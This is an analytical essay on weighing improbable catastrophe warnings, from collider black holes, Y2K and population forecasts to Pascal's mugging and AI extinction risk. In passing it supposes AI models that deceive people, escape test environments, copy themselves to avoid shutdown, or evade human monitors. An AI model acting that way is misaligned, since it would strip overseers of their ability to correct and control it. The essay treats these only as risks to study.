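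One answer is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays have hit the Earth for billions of years, many of them with more energy than the collider can reach. But a black hole from a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might fly straight through the planet, while one from the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous ones fail:

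1. Several different physical theories imply that the black holes would evaporate.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
3. If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, some would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. Any that worked faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and astronomers can see that these stars are very old.

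This convinced most physicists but not the critics in Hawaii, who lost in court. The collider has produced collisions at record energies since 2010 without harming anyone.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues were less interested in black holes than in what a very small probability means. Suppose a careful report concludes that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. That is its probability if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The probability we actually need is

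$$P(X) = P(X|A) \times P(A) + P(X|\text{not }A) \times P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6}$$

The result is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so refining the report's figure would hardly change the result.

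Serious flaws are fairly common. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers got the same scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals. Physicists also make mistakes when lives are at stake. Los Alamos produced the report on burning the atmosphere in 1946. In 1954, the laboratory's designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

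An argument's structure also affects how easily it fails. An earlier safety report for a collider on Long Island put the risk of a different disaster below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument depended on about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Giddings and Mangano give three arguments, and there is danger only if all three fail. If each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. The three arguments rely on some of the same physics, so the real figure would be higher.

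Some physicists have given probabilities that nobody could justify in this way. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>-40</sup> at an Oxford conference. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he was wrong and the world ended would be 10<sup>28</sup> times larger.

The probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails is the hardest number to estimate. Ord and colleagues admitted that we have very little idea what it is. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a flaw in the argument were 1 in 10,000, this probability would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be confident it was that low, and wanted more work done before the collider ran.

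That seems too cautious for the LHC, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The Long Island collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in its safety case. It relied partly on the Earth's survival, but we would observe that even if we had just been very lucky. When they corrected this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year. If a safety report turns out to be worthless, we return to what we believed before we read it, and we already believed that a black hole disaster would require a long chain of unlikely assumptions to be true. Ord and colleagues are right that 10<sup>-40</sup> can't be anyone's real probability of disaster, but their figure of one in a million only illustrates the method and isn't an estimate for any collider.

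They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of one in a billion, the 10% chance that they were right would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million. They deny that their reasoning would forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which that could end the world, so dropping the pencil seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it.

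### The famines that didn't come

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. Little about this seemed odd at the time. Ehrlich was an articulate professor who often appeared on the Tonight Show. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before, and India had recently needed huge shipments of American grain after two droughts.

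His forecast gave a date, so it could be checked. Famines killed perhaps a few million people in the 1970s, which was terrible but nowhere near the hundreds of millions he had predicted. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers planted the new varieties that Borlaug had bred. In the year Ehrlich's book came out, the harvest was so large that local officials closed schools to store grain in them. Later, birth rates fell as well. Many people changed their minds because of this, but in 2009 Ehrlich wrote that his book had been too optimistic.

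He can't claim that his warning prevented the famines, because Borlaug had begun his work in the 1940s. Ehrlich's mistake was to assume that people's needs would keep growing while their ability to meet them would not. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls an even bolder forecast. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois had fitted a curve to estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years:

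$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *t* is the year. Like the curve for world output that reaches infinity in 2047, this one goes to infinity on a particular date, which they worked out to be a Friday the 13th. For 1975 it gives 3.6 billion people, and there were about 4 billion. For 2020 it gives nearly 27 billion, when there were fewer than 8 billion. The Friday came and went. They had published in Science, so a good journal was no protection either.

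False alarms about population also did harm. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticizes a scientific journal for calling Ehrlich a "visionary" without mentioning that he wanted the United States to help India sterilize men by force. In 1976 India sterilized millions of people, many against their will. Many others also pushed for population control, so Ehrlich bears only part of the blame, but frightening forecasts make such measures easier to defend.

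### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read the "00" of 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971, when few people cared what their software would do in 29 years. In 1993 a Canadian consultant, Peter de Jager, described the problem in a Computerworld article titled "Doomsday 2000". The idea that two missing digits might bring down civilization sounded odd, and some preachers were already excited about the date. Many of the consultants who warned about the bug also sold repairs.

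The year 2000 bug was the easiest of these dangers to check. An engineer could set a computer's clock to the last minute of 1999 and wait. Many programs failed this test, which persuaded banks, power companies and governments to look for the other faulty programs. Common estimates put the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion.

Very little broke on January 1, 2000. One of the more serious failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and wrongly told them they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were largely a waste of money.

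A quiet New Year can't show whether the danger was serious, because both sides would have expected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a quiet night was 0.9 if the danger was serious and the repairs worked, and 0.99 if there was never much danger. The likelihood ratio is 0.91, so the quiet night is almost no evidence against a serious danger. Places that made few repairs are more informative. Perhaps only 30% of them would have had a quiet night if the danger was serious, compared with 99% otherwise. A quiet night there has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which cuts the odds of a serious danger by more than two thirds.

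Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that did little to fix the bug also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses relied less on old computer systems and often used software that someone else had already fixed. The bug was real, and programmers found and corrected it in thousands of systems, but the predictions of collapse were probably exaggerated. Nobody can know what would have happened to a large bank that left its systems alone, because the large banks repaired theirs.

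People also prevented most of the damage from ozone depletion, but in that case scientists had measured the loss before the treaty and could watch the recovery afterwards.

### What separated the true alarms from the false ones

The evidence for the true alarms grew as people with no stake in them investigated. The Alvarezes weren't trying to protect the Earth from asteroids, and the scientists at Halley were continuing measurements begun in the 1950s, long before anyone worried about CFCs. COVID-19 cases rose in one country after another. The fears about bombs and black holes weakened as physicists examined them, and Ehrlich's forecast looked worse with each good harvest.

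The warnings also differed in whether they allowed for people to respond. Rowland said what would happen if companies kept making CFCs, which allowed for the possibility that they would stop. Ehrlich said nothing could help, so he had to be right about agriculture, birth rates and governments all at once.

Neither credentials nor ridicule nor financial interest separated true alarms from false ones. Teller, Ehrlich and von Foerster were all distinguished scientists. People laughed at warnings about both asteroids and black holes, but hardly anyone laughed at Ehrlich. Some people stood to gain from the warnings about asteroids and the year 2000, while the companies with an interest in ozone stood to gain from denying the danger.

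These lessons are clearer in hindsight. In 1975 the case against CFCs consisted of some laboratory chemistry, a measurement that the gases were building up, and a long calculation. Nobody had found the ozone hole yet, but a listener could have asked what measurement would test the theory and whether anyone was making it.

### Why seven famous cases can't give a success rate

Three of the seven alarms were true, but this doesn't show that strange warnings are right 43% of the time. These cases are famous because they make good stories, and people tend to remember a ridiculed warning if it came true. Suppose eccentric people give 1,000 warnings and 10 are right. If people remember those 10 and only 5 of the 990 wrong ones, two thirds of the remembered warnings will be true, although the real rate is 1%. Collecting only failed prophecies would instead make strange warnings look less reliable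 than they are.

To measure the rate, a historian would have to choose a set of warnings in advance, such as every warning of disaster in one newspaper over ten years, and find out what came of each one. The historian would still have to decide which messengers counted as odd.

That would be a problem with the seven cases too. Most of the people who first raised these dangers were scientists, doctors or programmers who knew something about the subject. Their claims were strange, or their opponents made them look strange. The programmers who worried about a virus were perhaps the closest to the early writers on AI risk, and some were the same people. So these cases are some reassurance to a listener who fears being taken in by a chemist's strange claim, but much less if the claim comes from a self-taught blogger.

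### Where AI differs

The US National Academies have estimated how often objects of various sizes hit the Earth, to within about a factor of two. Extinction by AI has no such frequency, and we can't observe it elsewhere first, as we have observed impacts on Jupiter. The nearest equivalent to those observations is a smaller AI accident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The theory behind AI risk is also in dispute. Bethe could compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, because physicists agreed on how to calculate both. Nobody can yet calculate whether training will give a powerful model a dangerous goal, so AI has no counterpart to the collider's safety reports.

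The argument about errors still applies to anyone who gives AI catastrophe a tiny probability. In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 at one in a million. If there was a 1% chance that their general picture of AI was badly wrong, and in that case a 1% chance of extinction by 2030, the estimate should have been at least 1 in 10,000. A careful forecaster will already have allowed for such errors, but one in a million leaves very little room for them. The argument hardly affects a moderate estimate such as 5%, but it also counts against a probability of 99.99%.

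The heads of the main AI companies have also signed statements about the risk of extinction, whereas CFC manufacturers denied the danger of their products for over a decade. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compares the worried AI researchers to Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. The night before the launch in January 1986, they argued for hours that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, their own managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's managers had claimed a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers thought it was about 1 in 100. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

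Price admits that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the system that failed, and NASA had a procedure for hearing objections, though it went wrong. The team also had evidence from earlier flights, on which seals had been damaged, whereas no AI researcher has that kind of evidence about extinction.

Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere may be the closer precedent. He was helping to build the bomb when he raised the possibility that it would kill everyone, and his colleagues took him seriously. They found his mistake by calculation before they tested the bomb, but AI developers have no calculation that could show whether fears about AI are mistaken.

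| Danger | Who raised it | What seemed odd | What people could check | What changed minds | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Astronomers and geologists | The sky might fall, and weapons scientists wanted to shoot at it | Iridium, craters, counts of asteroids | The crash on Jupiter, a false alarm and two films | The danger is real; astronomers have found about 95% of the largest asteroids |
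| Ozone loss | Two chemists | Spray cans might damage the sky | Laboratory chemistry, ozone measurements | Academy reviews, then the Antarctic hole | A treaty in 1987 and a slow recovery |
| COVID-19 | A Wuhan doctor and outbreak trackers, then programmers and investors | People prepared for a disease that had hardly reached them | How fast cases were growing | Overwhelmed hospitals in Italy | About 15 million excess deaths in two years |
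| Burning atmosphere | A physicist who was helping to build the bomb | One explosion might end the world | Energy gained and lost by hot air | Bethe's calculation | No fire in over 500 atmospheric explosions |
| Collider black holes | Outside critics who drew on physicists' papers | A laboratory might swallow the Earth | Cosmic rays, the age of dense stars | Three separate safety arguments | No harm since 2010 |
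| Mass famine in the 1970s | A Stanford biologist | Very little | Harvests and deaths by a fixed date | Larger harvests | The forecast failed |
| Year 2000 bug | Programmers and consultants | Two missing digits might cause a collapse | Computers with their clocks set forward | Failed tests | Few failures, and a lasting dispute about why |
| AI catastrophe | Bloggers and philosophers, later AI researchers and company heads | Machines might kill everyone, as in films | Some steps, such as whether models deceive people or escape from tests | Faster progress, warnings from insiders, the Hugging Face break-in | Unknown |

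## How much attention an unproven risk deserves

People can decide how much time to spend on the question of AI catastrophe without knowing whether one will happen. A doctor who orders a heart tracing for a patient with chest pain usually expects a normal result. She orders it because the test is cheap and a missed heart attack can kill. She would need much better evidence to open the patient's chest, even though the danger is the same.

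Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, a rule he calls "big bang, low bar." He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price infers that the burden of proof lies with those who want to ignore the risk of extinction by AI.

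That seems right if setting the risk aside means refusing to look at it. But taking a risk seriously can mean anything from reading an article to banning a technology, and a ban needs a stronger justification. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the acceptable risk from AI. Nobody could show that a powerful new AI system is that safe. It's easy to accept his standard as a reason to investigate, but requiring developers to meet it before they build anything would come close to a ban.

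### From an hour's reading to a ban

The least demanding response to a strange warning is to spend an hour reading about it. That is worth the time if the claim isn't obviously false and a lot depends on it. But even an hour is too much to spend on every warning, since 1,000 of them would take about half a working year.

An expert review takes several specialists away from other work for weeks or months. It makes sense when the argument still seems plausible after the hour's reading and raises a question specialists could answer. A research programme costs far more and lasts for years, so a funder should first know that specialists can't settle the question with what they have, and that some experiment or calculation would help. A programme is also harder to end than a review, because it creates jobs for people who will later argue that it should continue.

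Restrictions need the strongest evidence because they apply to people who never agreed to them. A false alarm that leads to a review wastes some money, but false alarms about overpopulation helped governments justify forced sterilization. Before restricting a technology, a government needs good reason to think the danger is probable enough, the restriction would reduce it, and no milder measure would be enough.

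Sometimes there is no time to take these steps in order. If COVID-19 cases had kept doubling every five days, they would have multiplied about 260,000-fold during a three-month expert review. Urgency can justify acting on weaker evidence, but anyone who claims it should be able to explain what harm waiting would cause.

The AI company staff who signed the July 2026 letter asked for tools that could slow AI development, and building those tools would take a research programme. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. Someone can support the research and oppose the ban without changing their estimate of the risk.

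### What a review is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can pay $1 million for an expert review of a risk that is real with probability 1%. If the risk is real, the review finds it half the time, and the government then averts $1 billion of harm. If the risk isn't real, there is a 5% chance that the review raises a false alarm, which costs $20 million in needless precautions. In millions of dollars, the expected net gain is

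$$0.01 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 - 0.99 \times 0.05 \times 20 - 1 = 5 - 0.99 - 1 \approx 3$$

The review is worth paying for, although it has only a 1 in 200 chance of doing any good. The table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the review to lose money.

| Input | In the example | The review loses money if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the risk is real | 1% | below about 0.4% |
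| Chance of finding a real risk | 50% | below about 20% |
| Harm averted | $1 billion | below about $400 million |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | above about 20% |
| Cost of a false alarm | $20 million | above about $81 million |
| Cost of the review | $1 million | above about $4 million |

Several small errors together can reverse the answer too. If the probability were 0.7%, the chance of finding a real risk were 35%, and the harm averted were $800 million, the review would lose a little money.

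Suppose the government skips the review and takes the precautions immediately. It averts the $1 billion if the risk is real and wastes $20 million if it isn't, so its expected result is

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000 - 0.99 \times 20 = -9.8$$

or a loss of nearly $10 million. A 1% risk justifies the review but not the precautions. Once the probability rises above about 3.5%, though, the government does better to act without a review, because the review would miss half of the real dangers.

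If the review raises an alarm, the risk is still probably not real. There are about ten false alarms for every true one, so the probability rises from 1% to only 9%. The precautions are justified even so, because at 9% their expected benefit is about five times their expected cost. A government that would ignore the alarm shouldn't pay for the review.

The weakest number for AI catastrophe is the chance that a review finds the truth. The physicists who reviewed the collider had evidence from very old stars, whereas a panel on extinction by AI might only report that experts disagree. A review is much more likely to find an answer if it asks a narrower question, such as whether a particular model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

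The harm from extinction is also far more than $1 billion. If the example used $1 trillion instead, the review would be worth its cost even if the probability were only 1 in 250,000. If the harm were large enough, any probability above zero would justify the review, and the method starts to give absurd answers.

### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs whatever they give up for it. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, perhaps including one who rewards only atheists, so the infinite rewards cancel out.

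Yudkowsky found a version in which nothing is infinite and described it in 2007 in *Pascal’s Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers:

$$3\uparrow\uparrow 3 = 3^{3^3} = 3^{27} = 7{,}625{,}597{,}484{,}987$$

With three arrows, the number is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s, and with four it is vastly larger.

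The stranger is almost certainly lying. But in Solomonoff induction, one standard way of assigning probabilities, a hypothesis's probability depends only on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the probability, so 100 extra bits divide it by about 10<sup>30</sup>. A program needs very few bits to produce a number far larger than 10<sup>30</sup>, so the stranger can raise the stakes much faster than the probability falls. The expected number of deaths is still enormous, and anyone who followed this arithmetic would have to obey whoever named the biggest number.

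Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated this way. People would laugh at the mugger, but such an AI might sacrifice everything on Earth because of a tiny chance that the threat was real.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over. Pascal sensibly answers that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to pay. Then the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise at all, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain in happy days is

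$$10^{18} \times 10^{-16} - 1 = 99$$

and Pascal, who finds no flaw in the mathematics, hands over the wallet.

Philosophers and bloggers have proposed several remedies, and each has a drawback. Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which assigns a story a lower probability the more people it puts at one person's mercy. This turns Pascal's first answer into a general rule. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also penalize stories that are probable enough to deserve attention. If the penalty were as large as the mugger's number, even a long series of witnessed miracles couldn't make the threat credible.

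People could also ignore every probability below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this approach but concedes that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off also allows small risks to add up unnoticed. If it were 1 in a million, a factory could expose its neighbours to 1,000 separate hazards, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of killing them, and ignore a total risk of about 1 in 2,000.

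Another remedy is to cap how good or bad any outcome can be considered. The mugger then can't make his offer attractive by naming ever larger numbers. The drawback is that near the limit, a disaster that kills a trillion people counts as hardly worse than one that kills a billion. Such a limit also matters in the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. There, a planner who acts for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might choose not to develop transformative AI if some risk remained. But if there is no limit to how much people gain from greater wealth, a small chance of a wonderful future can outweigh extinction, and the planner might develop the AI despite the risk.

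Yudkowsky also considered treating hypotheses as less probable if they require a lot of computation. But the real universe requires a lot of computation, so under that rule we would have to suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop. He found no solution, but said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

### Why 10% is different, if it means anything

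Critics sometimes call the case for worrying about AI a Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, a 1% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of 80 million lives. With Pascal's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the expected loss would be less than a millionth of one life. Someone who believes in a 1% risk therefore doesn't need the mugger's gigantic numbers to justify concern.

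An individual donor may be closer to Pascal's position. Suppose a donation has a 1 in 10 trillion chance of preventing extinction. Counting only people alive today, it saves 0.0008 lives on average, which is a poor result for most donations. Counting 10<sup>16</sup> possible future people, it saves 1,000. Even if the donor has good reason to believe the risk is 10%, they may still be relying on the tiny probability that their donation makes the difference. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* updates Bostrom's dialogue with a mugger who wants a pint of beer. Instead of claiming magic powers, he appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. A government that can change the risk by a measurable amount doesn't have to rely on such a small probability.

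Price's answer also depends on the claimed probabilities having some basis. A mugger who knew Bostrom's argument would claim a probability of 10%, and a listener shouldn't multiply an unsupported number by eight billion. But the listener still has to estimate the probability from the arguments, and would need strong reasons to put it as low as Pascal did.

### Does the fear of extinction crowd out present harms?

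Even a risk that deserves attention might get too much of it. In June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of extinction encouraged an arms race and let company executives dominate the debate. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says people should of course worry about the apocalypse, but that it is taking attention away from things governments can still influence, such as whether AI assists workers or replaces them (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

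Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the strongest version of this objection in their 2023 article, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people look to one another to decide what deserves attention. Remedies can also conflict. A ban on publishing AI models openly might help to contain a dangerous one, but it could also protect large companies from competition and make models harder for outsiders to inspect. Richards and colleagues add that work on present harms doesn't get in the way of preventing extinction, and may help.

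They don't want research on extinction to stop, only to rank below work on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They would raise its priority if certain warning signs appeared, for example if machines began to run the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, without human help. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that some of these signs might appear only after someone had built a superintelligence, which could find a way around the people watching for them. (One author of the first article is a vice president at Google, and one author of the reply works for the Future of Life Institute, so a reader can find a motive on either side.)

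*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. The items about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which participants still thought were more likely than extinction.

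The results were less clear than the title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. All these measures were ratings, so participants could rate every problem as serious, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

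Legislation is a better test, because legislators have to choose which problems to act on. American states passed 144 AI laws in 2025, 67 of them on deepfakes, up from 99 AI laws the year before, according to MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. The laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models, came from California and New York. By July 1, 2026, states had passed another 109 AI laws, 14 of them on companion chatbots, while only Illinois was close to adopting a new safety law for frontier models (Babwah Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*).

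Babwah Brennen does describe a near total collapse of broad protection against one present harm, discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado greatly weakened its law on the subject. Fear of extinction probably didn't cause this, since states were passing hardly any laws about extinction either. Babwah Brennen thinks pressure from the Trump administration may have steered states towards child safety and data centres. This happened before the warnings of September 2026, so it can't show whether those warnings have distracted legislators.

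Attention to extreme risks is more plausibly a threat to work on other harms when they share a single agenda. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concentrated on extreme risks. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) finds a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mostly hypothetical ones that leading international initiatives discuss. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally deals with global dangers, just as climate summits deal with warming more than with local air pollution. This is a fair defence of one summit, but it doesn't help people whose problems never get their own meeting.

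The law may lead companies to favour present harms. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies give priority to risks that regulators already cover, such as hate speech, because ignoring them can lead to fines. The harms it considers neglected, addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, are also present harms, so concern about one present harm may also crowd out another. Experts' worries are spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three AI risks out of 24 that concerned them most for the years to 2030. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them chose. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

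*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should assume by default that one worry about AI doesn't weaken another. That is too strong as a rule, since Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. But many measures help with both kinds of danger. Outside testing and a duty to report serious incidents would help against a chatbot that harms children and against a model that escapes its test environment. For this reason, Price recommends that researchers work on both together.

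So far, there is little sign that fear of extinction has reduced public concern about present harms or stopped states from legislating on them. That fear may well have taken up time at summits and in the news. Much of the disagreement, like the one over TESCREAL, is really about how likely extinction is.

### What to ask about a strange warning

A non-expert who hears a strange warning can ask the following questions in order. The early ones take only a few minutes and often make the later ones unnecessary.

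1. What does the speaker think will happen, and by when? Without an outcome and a date, nobody can check the forecast.
2. Would it matter if the chance were 1% and we counted only people alive today? If the warning impresses only when it includes trillions of future lives, it is close to a Pascal's mugging.
3. Could anyone do something about it? A review is worth paying for only if its result could change what people do.
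4. Can I follow the argument? If so, I should read it together with its best critic, and I can then mostly forget how the speaker dresses or lives. If bad arguments on the subject often convince me, I should give my own reaction less weight and ask which experts would have noticed a mistake.
5. Would this person have given the warning even if there were no danger? Their record, their financial interests and what they gave up to speak all help to answer this. If they would have, their word is not evidence either way.
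6. What could someone measure, and is anyone measuring it? For the warning about spray cans, the thing to measure was the ozone layer.
7. What is the cheapest step that could change my mind? After an hour's reading, it may be a second hour with a critic, or support for a review of one narrow question. Someone who asks for a ban straight away should be able to explain why the cheaper steps would come too late.
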